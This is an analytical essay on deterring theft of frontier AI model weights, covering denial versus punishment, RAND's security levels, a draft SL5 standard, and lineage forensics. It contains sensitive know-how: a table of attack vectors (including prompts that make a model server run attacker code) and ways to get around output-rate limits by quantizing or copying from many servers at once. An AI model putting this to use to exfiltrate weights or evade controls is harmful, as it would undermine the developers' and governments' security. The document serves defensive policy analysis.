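# Deterrence by denial versus deterrence by detection for frontier model weights

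## Weight theft and the ways to deter it

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Training one produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file and has enough computing power can run the model. States therefore have a reason to steal weights from one another's companies, and developers and governments have a reason to deter them. Strategists distinguish two main types of deterrence. Deterrence by denial means guarding the weights so well that an attempt looks likely to fail or to require too many resources. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty afterwards, which depends on somebody recognising the stolen model and tracing it to the thief. Some defence writers have added deterrence by detection, the idea that a rival holds back when it expects others to notice and expose what it does. Budgets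 are limited, so money spent on tracing stolen models is not available for guarding the weights.

### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, uses "weights" to mean all the parameters that a model learns in training. A language model performs a long series of arithmetic operations on its input, and the weights are the numbers it applies at each step. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them using a massive dataset to improve the output. Everything the finished model can do, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry, depends on the weights.

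A copy of a model's weights gives nearly everything the original gives because the expensive work of training is already done. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of an earlier generation. Reproducing such weights without stealing them takes the same chips, data and research, while someone with a copy needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference, which means running the finished model. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) in 2024. The architecture, which is the layout of the model's arithmetic, is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, harder to keep secret, and possible to infer from the structure of the weights themselves.

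The developer also cannot monitor or restrict how the thief uses the copy, or end that use by closing an account, and nobody can recall it. By 2024 at least one leading model had leaked permanently, and RAND considered a second case arguable, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. These leaks are good evidence that copies cannot be recovered, but much weaker evidence about what a state's intelligence service could steal from a developer trying hard to stop it.

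A thief with the weights has this year's model but lacks much of the know-how for building next year's. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats that know-how as a separate asset, spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that pace, training a model to the same level two years later would take about an eighth of the computing power. Careful study of the weights reveals some of these innovations, but the stolen model will quickly become outdated if the thief cannot keep up with the rest.

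Distillation is another way to acquire a rival's capabilities, and it doesn't require obtaining the weights. A company sends the rival's model many questions, often through the same interface that paying customers use, and trains its own model on the answers. The company still needs a base model, chips and skilled people, and its model imitates the original only in what the collected answers cover, whereas stealing the weights yields the identical model at once. Distillation and weight theft also require different defences, because securing the servers that store the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking questions, and suspending suspicious accounts doesn't stop an intruder from copying the weights.

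### Denial and punishment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a 1959 Princeton monograph, when the worry was a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, denial meant having the forces to stop the Soviet army from taking territory, and punishment meant threatening nuclear retaliation if it did. Snyder defined deterrence itself more broadly, as the power to dissuade by threatening a sanction or even promising a reward, and added that it "does not have to depend on military force" (quoted in De Spiegeleire, Holynska and colleagues, *Reimagining Deterrence*, 2018). Trade sanctions on a state that steals weights would therefore count, and so would criminal charges against its hackers.

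Snyder also separated deterrence from defence. Defence reduces what an enemy is able to do, while deterrence changes what the enemy intends to do. A security measure can do both or only one. If a developer has strong security that no foreign intelligence service knows about, it will defeat break-ins without discouraging any. Denial deters by changing what Gallagher (2019), in *State of Deterrence by Denial*, calls the attacker's "estimate of the probability of gaining his objective," which can be too high or too low. RAND's five security levels for weights, SL1 to SL5, measure defence, because each is defined by the attackers it should stop. How much a given level deters depends on what would-be thieves believe about the developer's security.

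Yamashita uses Snyder's monograph to compare punishment with denial. Punishment would do heavy damage, but the defender is generally unlikely to carry it out, because retaliation invites retaliation in return, and the attacker has trouble calculating how bad the damage would be. Denial does lighter damage that is easier to estimate, and the attacker can be much surer of meeting it. The comparison fits weight theft well. Access controls operate during a break-in without any political decision, while punishing the theft requires a government to decide, perhaps months later, that the stolen file is worth a quarrel with a powerful rival.

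Punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US Sandia National Laboratories, lists as an advantage of denial that it doesn't require identifying the attacker quickly and with high confidence.

Snyder conceded that no absolutely sharp line divides the two functions, and weight theft has borderline cases. An intelligence service that attacks a well-guarded developer may use up a rare software flaw or expose an agent it spent years placing. These losses hurt the service much as a penalty would, but they result from the defender's security rather than a decision to punish. It makes sense to class them under denial, as losses an attacker risks by trying.

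It is harder to settle how much deterrence is enough. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), Joseph Nye warns against borrowing the standard of the nuclear age, when the aim was to prevent every attack. Hostile acts in cyberspace are more like crime, which governments keep trying to deter even though they can't prevent all of it. Weight theft fits neither model well. It is espionage, which states practise all the time, but a single success gives the thief a permanent copy.

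### Whether detection is a third kind

The fullest statement of deterrence by detection comes from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a research institute in Washington. *Deterrence by Detection* (Mahnken, Sharp and Kim, 2020) addresses the concern that China or Russia might seize a neighbour's territory before the United States could react. It proposes keeping drones constantly over six areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the Baltics, using 92 aircraft at an operating cost of about $1.4 billion a year. The premise is that rivals are less likely to act if they know that someone is always watching and can publicise what they do. The drones do not need to be stealthy, because they are meant to be seen. They also do not need to detect everything, as long as the chance of detection is high enough to create doubt among the other side's leaders.

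This proposal relies on both denial and punishment. Early warning supports denial by letting American and allied forces gather in time to make an attack fail. Exposure punishes the aggressor by damaging its reputation and supplying evidence that justifies countermeasures. If the warning moved no troops and the exposure had no consequences, it is hard to see why being watched would deter anyone. Detection therefore deters through the denial or punishment it makes possible. The historical examples that Mahnken and colleagues offer fit this reading. American officials released photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and footage of Iranian ships laying mines in the Persian Gulf in 1987, when the acts were already under way. The images supported a response but had not prevented the acts.

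Only half of the CSBA concept applies once weights have been stolen, because detection can no longer help to stop the theft. An alarm inside the developer's network that detects the file as it leaves does give warning, and it belongs with denial. Lineage forensics, which tests whether a suspect model derives from a particular earlier one, can be used only after the thief has the weights. Unlike a drone over the Taiwan Strait, which can help to stop an invasion, a lineage test can deter only through what happens to the thief next.

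Emily Harding argued against deterrence by detection in *Bad Idea*, a December 2021 essay for a series by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Her first objection was that the necessary technology was still largely hypothetical, including sensors that could watch a huge area continuously, software to process what they collected, and ways to see through deliberate deception. An adversary that evaded detection would learn that it could carry on. Harding considered the lack of will to respond a more serious flaw. Russia had denied one act after another, from taking Crimea to meddling in elections, and had suffered limited consequences. Publishing the evidence might also reveal how the United States had obtained it, and the resulting loss of intelligence could outweigh the benefit of shaming the culprit.

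In a note at the start of the essay, Harding calls detection the foundation of any deterrence strategy, whether by denial or punishment. That is plainly right for punishment but goes too far for denial, since good locks can deter a thief whom nobody detects.

Trachtenberg (2023), in *The Fallacy of "Deterrence by Detection"*, adds three cases in which detection did not deter. Exposing the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as a breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not stop Soviet cheating. When two American administrations told Russia they knew about a cruise missile prohibited by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, Russia denied the violation and kept deploying the missile. Russia also invaded Ukraine in February 2022 after the United States had published a large amount of intelligence about its military build-up.

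Supporters of detection can reply that exposure itself harms a state, even if no government acts afterwards. Uribe and colleagues recognise "deterrence by norms" as a type of deterrence, in which a state refrains because it expects the damage to its reputation to outweigh the gain. Trachtenberg reports an example that supporters of detection like to cite. In November 2022 American officials made public their intelligence that Iran might attack Saudi Arabia or Iraq, and no attack came. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran had really meant to attack, and the same difficulty applies to every apparent success. It also makes the record look better for the critics, because failures of deterrence make the news while successes leave no visible event to report. The Ukrainian case counts against threatened punishment at least as much as against exposure, because Vladimir Putin said in advance that the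 West would probably impose sanctions and invaded anyway.

The threat of reputational damage deters some states more than others. Chicago Policy Review's *Creating Safe Cyberspace* (2017), a review of Nye's article, notes that such damage has little effect on North Korea, which has only weak ties to the world economy. A state whose AI companies want foreign customers and investors has more to lose from proof that its leading model is stolen. But it could respond by hiding the theft better instead of giving it up.

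The reply succeeds, but it means that detection is not a third category of deterrence. If exposure hurts, it is a penalty, and it can't be imposed without detection. Harding's objection then becomes a question of whether the penalty, with or without added sanctions, is large enough to deter a state that badly wants the weights.

### An inequality for the thief's choice

That question is easier to handle with symbols. A thief tries to steal the weights when

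*s*(*V* − *qP*) > *c*

Here *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* is what the weights are worth to the thief, and *c* is the cost of trying, which the thief pays whether or not the attempt works. *P* is the penalty, including any loss of reputation, measured in the same currency as *V*. *q* is the chance that somebody detects a successful theft, attributes it to the right state and punishes that state. Each of those steps can fail, so *q* may be low even when the forensic tests are excellent.

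*P* covers only penalties that follow a successful theft. Lineage forensics can examine only stolen models, so in this inequality a thief whose attempt fails loses only *c*. A government might also punish a failed break-in that it discovered from network records. That would add to deterrence, but not through lineage forensics.

Older formulas require less punishment for deterrence to work. Yamashita reproduces one by the political scientist Alexander George, in which deterrence is likely to succeed when *p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*, where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* and *R* are the cost and the estimated damage to the aggressor, and *B* is the benefit of attacking. George counts the benefit only if no retaliation comes, which assumes that retaliation wipes out the gain. That may suit an invading army that can be driven out of the province it took. But a state that suffers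 sanctions for stealing weights still has the weights, so *V* is not discounted in this way. With a benefit of $10 billion and a one-in-five chance of retaliation, George's formula requires more than $40 billion of cost and damage. If the thief keeps the gain, and the theft is certain to succeed and costs nothing, the threshold is $50 billion.

Dividing both sides by *s* and rearranging shows that *P* must exceed (*V* − *c*/*s*)/*q* to deter theft. The term *c*/*s* is what a persistent thief would spend, on average, for each successful theft. The following numbers are invented only to show how the variables interact. The weights are worth $10 billion to the thief, and *q* is 0.2 throughout.

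| Security (invented cases) | *s* | *c* | *c*/*s* | *P* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | $0.1bn | $0.2bn | $49bn |
| Stronger | 0.1 | $0.5bn | $5bn | $25bn |
| Stronger still | 0.05 | $0.5bn | $10bn | no penalty needed |

With weak security, the threatened penalty has to be almost five times the value of the weights to deter a thief, who expects to escape it four times out of five. Stronger security roughly halves the penalty needed. Once the chance of success falls to one in twenty, the expected gain of $0.5 billion only equals the cost of trying, so the thief has no reason to try even if nobody would ever trace the model.

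The two effects of security multiply each other. In the weak case, cutting *s* to 0.1 while keeping *c* at $0.1 billion lowers the required penalty only to $45 billion. Raising *c* to $0.5 billion while keeping *s* at 0.5 also gives $45 billion. Doing both lowers it to $25 billion. If attempts cost nothing, *s* no longer affects the required penalty, because any thief who expects to gain from a successful theft will keep trying, however poor the odds. Defences that block attackers but let them try again at no cost may therefore protect the weights for a time, but they do not deter theft.

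The inequality also shows how severe exposure would have to be to deter theft on its own. Even if forensics were perfect and every theft led to public proof of guilt (*q* = 1), *P* would have to exceed $9.8 billion under weak security, nearly the full value of the weights. If embarrassment is the only penalty, the thief must want to avoid it about as much as it wants the model. Some states may be that sensitive about some models, but Trachtenberg's cases give little reason to expect it of a great power that regards the weights as vital.

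All five quantities are the thief's own estimates, which leaves some room for the doubt that Mahnken and colleagues hope to create. Nye observes that an attacker knows what it did but cannot be sure how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. A cautious thief may therefore put *q* well above its true value. An overconfident one may put it at zero, and then no penalty, however large, will deter it.

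## Denial: what RAND's security levels stop and where developers stand

In the thief's inequality, the chance that an attempt succeeds (*s*) and the cost of trying (*c*) both depend on how well the developer guards the weights. Outsiders can't observe either, because intelligence services rarely publish their successes or failures, so they usually use RAND's scale of five security levels instead. Each level indicates which kinds of attacker the developer's security should usually defeat, though it doesn't give a figure for *s*.

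### How RAND built the scale

RAND drew mainly on interviews with 32 experts (its conclusion says 31). Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, and four had worked at such companies earlier. Six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. With their help, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. RAND included a technique if it found evidence that someone had used the technique against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several of them vouched for attacks that used it but had never become public.

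| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a second, less secure copy of the weights |
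| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Writing a prompt that makes the model's server run the attacker's code |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planting a device, or an armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the developer installs |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting a spy hired |

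Many of these techniques are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Each category is also a separate route to the weights, so strong defenses against one don't make up for weak defenses against another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose the weights if a researcher has left a copy on an ordinary server. The AI-specific category includes distillation because RAND set out to cover mimicking a model as well as copying it.

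RAND sorted attacking operations into five categories of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). The experts then scored how likely a single operation in each category would be to carry out each technique, from 1 for low feasibility to 5 for high. They were asked to assume an average technology company with ordinary protection as the target and the most capable attacker in each category. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remained, so a high score for one technique doesn't mean a whole theft would probably succeed.

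The published scores are rough averages. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and RAND discarded opinions that contradicted known cases. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and about attackers up to OC3. They disagreed far more about state operations, especially about how many undisclosed software flaws states have and about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's emissions or timing.

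RAND warns that the scores may understate the threat. Many of its national security interviewees said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a list of known cases will miss much of what states can do.

Pricing a break-in at the full cost of the flaws it uses can also mislead. A flaw giving remote control of the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that keeps a stock of such flaws has already paid for them, so one more attack costs it much less. In the thief's inequality, *c* may therefore be low for the attackers most likely to want frontier weights. It isn't zero, because using a flaw can reveal it, and the state then loses it for every other operation.

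RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 on the technique the measure blocks. It then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 techniques scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against any of the eight.

### The five levels

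| Level | Attackers | What the security should do |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and more experienced hackers attacking targets at random | Likely stop them |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Likely stop most of them |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Likely stop them |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, which can run more than 100 a year | Likely stop most of them |
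| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | "Could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them |

RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, its highest security level, than for the lower levels. It says only that a developer could plausibly claim that SL5 would defeat a top-priority operation.

The operational capacities classify individual operations, so one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations, depending on how much effort it chooses to put into each target. A developer with SL4 security is reasonably safe from a capable state that treats its weights as one target among a hundred, but much less safe once the state makes them its top priority. As models become more valuable (a higher *V*), states become more likely to prioritise them, so the same security can become inadequate.

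SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that many companies already follow. At SL1, the developer encrypts the weights, limits who can open them, keeps them mainly with a standard cloud provider and installs software updates within about two weeks. At SL2, it keeps them only on servers, never on laptops, and requires staff to use a physical security key to reach them. The main task at SL2 is to apply these basics to every system. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

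### From SL3 upward

At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker already has an advantage, such as a job at the company, knowledge of a zero-day (a software flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about), or more time spent studying the system than its builders had. The developer therefore reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. Staff can use them only through a software interface designed to make copying difficult, and the code behind it is as simple as possible. Fewer people have access, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one of them. The developer also monitors how staff use the weights, plants decoys to expose intruders, and hires an elite outside team to try to steal the weights. At least two independent layers of security protect them.

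The measures against insiders also matter against states, even though states belong to higher categories. RAND explains that a recruiter can pose as anyone and adapt the story to the employee's beliefs, so a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee without asking them to betray the company to a rival power. For example, someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might agree to help what looks like an effort to slow it down. Limits on what any one employee can do work regardless of the employee's beliefs, and they also stop outsiders who have taken over an employee's computer.

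SL4 is the first level aimed at states. At the most important points, the developer relies on specialised devices instead of software and general-purpose hardware. These devices control every connection to the system that holds the weights, and hardware also protects the monitoring logs from tampering by intruders. The developer uses four independent layers of defence, more than at lower levels, because a state may hold many zero-days at once. It occasionally tests the integrity of its staff. It also vets its investors, since RAND lists financial leverage over a company as one way to gain access to its secrets.

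SL4 also calls for confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server can read them then. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a protected part of the processor that the server's operating system can't reach. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although the technology wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024.

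At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except where the developer needs them to serve customers. Even people with full access cannot enter the room that houses the weights unsupervised. The developer makes its own software and hardware or gets them from an extremely reliable supplier, and engineers prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as designed. Every answer takes the same time to generate, so attackers cannot use timing to learn about the model's internal workings. Physical protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

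SL5 also requires eight independent layers. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer stops half the attackers who reach it. Two layers let through a quarter of them, four let through about 6 percent, and eight let through 0.4 percent. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account opens five of the eight, attackers who take over that account face only three layers, and about 12 percent of them get through.

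### Why an output limit denies theft

One SL4 measure is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system holding the weights, which makes theft slow because the file is so large. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes, and it expected later models to be much larger. Copying two terabytes takes about 23 days at one megabyte a second and more than six years at ten kilobytes a second.

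A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Ten kilobytes of English is roughly 2,000 tokens, which takes a person several minutes to read. A small research team could therefore use the model all day within a limit that would make stealing the weights take years. By then the weights would have lost most of their value. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did for language models between 2012 and 2023, training a model of the same quality would take about 500 times less computing power after six years.

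The limit has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls a server can switch off a software limit. It denies theft even when other defences have failed, and slow copying also gives the developer weeks or years to notice the intruder. The limit also helps with deterrence because a developer can announce it to lower the thief's estimate of *s*. Many defences weaken when a developer describes them in public, but knowing about this limit doesn't make the connection any faster.

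A thief can shorten the wait by quantizing the model, which means storing each number with less precision. This can cut the file to a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality, reducing 23 days to about six and six years to about a year and a half. A thief could also copy from many servers at once. An intruder who controls a hundred servers that each hold the model can take a different slice of the file from each. At ten kilobytes a second per server, that adds up to a megabyte a second, so the limit must apply to the servers' combined output. The limit does not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so higher levels also require guards and ban personal devices. It also barely slows distillation, which needs only the model's ordinary answers.

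RAND describes the debate about output limits as heated. Some of its experts called the limits incredibly useful and said they would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. They may have disagreed partly because they were imagining different systems. For a model that only the developer's own researchers use, the arithmetic strongly supports a limit. A chatbot with millions of customers sends out far more than ten kilobytes of text a second, and an intruder can hide stolen data in that traffic.

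### How far the experts disagree

The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Their views there ranged from thinking that the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker to saying that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

If the pessimistic view is right and nothing seriously hinders an OC5 operation, money spent on SL5 barely changes *s* or *c*, and only the threat of punishment could deter the most capable states from theft. There is evidence for this view. RAND lists severe breaches of organisations that had invested heavily in security, including several US intelligence agencies, Google, Microsoft and the Iranian nuclear programme. On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had entered sensitive networks used by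 the CIA and FBI, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Reuters couldn't confirm the report.

These cases show that strong security can fail, but that isn't enough to support the pessimists' view. According to a press investigation that RAND cites, the sabotage of Iran's programme relied on a Dutch mole. Such an operation takes specialists and a lot of luck, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states carry out operations at this level infrequently. Defences that force a state to use such methods have raised *c*, even if they eventually fail. The optimistic view is harder to defend because it requires SL3 to stop the eight techniques that, by the experts' average scores, only OC4 and OC5 attackers can use.

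The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. A good interface eases this conflict by letting many people use the model while very few can access the weights file. The experts agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which contribute most to security, so RAND offers little help to a developer that can afford only half of the SL4 measures and has to choose among them.

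### A draft standard for SL5

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft released in March, is the most detailed public attempt to plan for SL5. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

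Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that its state has built up over decades. The task force mainly has in mind a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. SL5 is easier to design for such a company because a model that serves no customers can stay off the internet. RAND had judged that off-the-shelf products and standard practice couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

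The design places weight enclaves inside a larger network with no external connections. Researchers work on the larger network, and AI models run experiments there in confined environments. The enclaves are small groups of machines that hold the weights and do everything that needs direct access to them, including training and running the model. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Each enclave sits in a single building, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave it. A transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted disks.

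The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier with shielding against radio emissions, and wireless devices are banned. Two people with the highest of five internal clearances must be present at all times, and everyone else needs a continuous escort.

Today's AI chips fall short of the standard, which requires them to protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks still depend on a secure area in the server's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attack. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to press chip makers now because new security features take years to develop.

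The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to, but doesn't expect them to adopt it immediately. The first draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Companies can then avoid working under SL5 restrictions before they need to, but a state that expects a developer to tighten security in six months has a good reason to attempt the theft before then. Developers would need to decide to activate SL5 well before a model becomes worth a top-priority operation, or keep the decision quiet.

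The draft names three main open questions. The first is whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help, since they lack the powers behind an official security clearance. The second is how well companies can screen the outside data they need for training, which may contain hidden attacks on the model or its developer. Thiergart and colleagues say that even the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. The third is whether encryption can protect long-distance links between enclaves against a state attacker. If it can't, companies will struggle to train one model across several sites, because the machines would have to exchange updates by disk. The draft's additional *Open Questions* include an even more basic one, whether chips that meet the standard will be available in time.

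### What high security costs in productivity

RAND says that the cost and effort of security rise significantly from level to level, and that SL4 demands much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it. The added security also slows research. A researcher who could once open the weights and try an idea must now work through a restricted interface. In the SL5 draft, staff can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, so even a small change must be tested and signed first. RAND's SL5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. If a critical fault stops the isolated system, engineers aren't allowed to plug in an outside device to find the cause.

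Ordinary monitoring becomes harder too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* that techniques suited to an office network may not work at the speed data moves through AI systems. An operator who suspects an intrusion must also decide whether to isolate the affected machines, which is expensive because their computing time is lost.

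Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, made a similar point to the *Financial Times* in December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports her view that better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow development. If only one company accepts the delay, it risks falling behind its competitors, which is one reason developers invest less in security than the danger might justify.

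The conflict between security and productivity is easy to overstate. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity most, and their estimates of those measures' benefits and drawbacks varied widely. Some other measures would have little effect on productivity. A limit of ten kilobytes a second would hardly inconvenience a small team reading a model's answers, and removing forgotten copies of the weights wouldn't slow research. Cutting access, isolating networks and reviewing code slow work more, and defence against states depends on these measures.

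### Where developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it couldn't independently verify the report. An undated essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also puts frontier companies in general at broadly SL3. If that is right, the two companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a capable state that makes a serious effort. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what protection against China would need.

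Anthropic objected to how the assessments were described, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection has some merit, because outside reviewers could miss protections that a company keeps secret, though they could just as easily miss weaknesses. RAND also says that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial, and it never intended the levels as a complete standard or a test of compliance.

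Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. The company treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. SL4 is the first level meant to stop states, so whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below matters little for deterring them.

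A company that publicly rules state attacks out of scope gives a foreign intelligence service little reason to lower its estimate of *s*, though a capable service would probably have discovered the weakness anyway. Governments and customers also learn from the admission how exposed the weights are, which they need to know before they can press for better protection.

Reported break-ins suggest that the weakness extends beyond the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's staff messaging service, Slack, through flaws in other companies' products. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, describes a break-in at OpenAI that was part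 of a bug-hunting programme. None of these accounts describes a theft of weights, but access to staff messages exposes know-how that a stolen weights file lacks and helps an attacker plan the next step.

AI is also improving the attackers, which makes each level harder to maintain. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels and now proposes a national effort to reach SL5, expects AI models to make adversaries with fewer resources increasingly capable (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The suspected intruders at the CIA and FBI reportedly used Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks and lets hackers move quickly between organisations. Such automation lowers *c*. Because RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, security that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it if criminal groups can now do what only states could once do.

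In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve both security and alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. A delay of that length allows time to remove spare copies of the weights, cut access and fix known flaws, but it is far too short for the shielded buildings and redesigned chips in the SL5 draft, which companies would have to order years in advance.

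## Lineage forensics: what a suspect model can reveal

A developer whose security stops criminals but not states has to plan for a theft that succeeds. Any remaining deterrence depends on the penalty and on *q*, the chance that a successful theft brings punishment. Lineage forensics can raise *q* by helping investigators recognise the stolen model. The best tests are very accurate when investigators have the weights of both the suspect model and the developer's own. They are much less accurate when the suspect model is available only as an online service, and they can't be run at all if the thief keeps the model secret.

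### How a lineage test works

An exact copy is easy to recognise because identical files have the same cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole file. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that the hash stops matching after any change to the weights, and that people routinely fine-tune models (train them further for particular tasks), prune them (remove parts to make them smaller), quantize them or merge them with other models.

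Lineage tests therefore use features that survive such changes. Most of them follow the same steps:

1. The investigator picks a feature that a derivative should inherit and an independently trained model should lack.
2. They measure it in both models and reduce the comparison to a single score.
3. They compute the same score for models that they know are unrelated, and set a threshold above most or all of the results.
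4. If the suspect scores above the threshold, they report a match.

The test can miss a real derivative or wrongly match an unrelated model (a false positive). A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more derivatives. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen derivative scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

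A poorly chosen threshold can make unrelated models look related. REEF, an earlier method, compares models' activations (the numbers they compute internally while processing text) and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of comparison to seven models, none of which was derived from another. Even after correction for a statistical bias that inflates the scores, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, so an investigator using the 0.5 threshold would not have identified any pair as unrelated.

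### Fingerprints planted before a theft

A developer can plant a feature in the model. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 300 short texts about two invented families and trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on them. The investigator gives a suspect model the first half of each text and measures how closely its continuation matches the real second half, then does the same with texts that the developer never planted. The final score is the AUC for distinguishing the two sets of results.

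The marked models scored 100% and an unmarked one scored 55%, close to guessing. After fine-tuning on three public datasets, the marked models scored between 62% and 100%. The lowest score is barely above the unmarked model's, so it would be poor evidence. Two older methods, which teach the model a fixed reply to a secret phrase, did much worse, with their marks disappearing completely in 14 of 18 fine-tuning trials.

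Planted fingerprints have an advantage in a dispute. An accused company can say that its model resembles another because both learned from the same public text, but it can't easily explain why its model can describe the habits of a family that the developer invented and never published. The test also needs only the suspect model's answers. However, the developer has to plant the texts before the theft, and a spy with access to the weights may find the list of texts.

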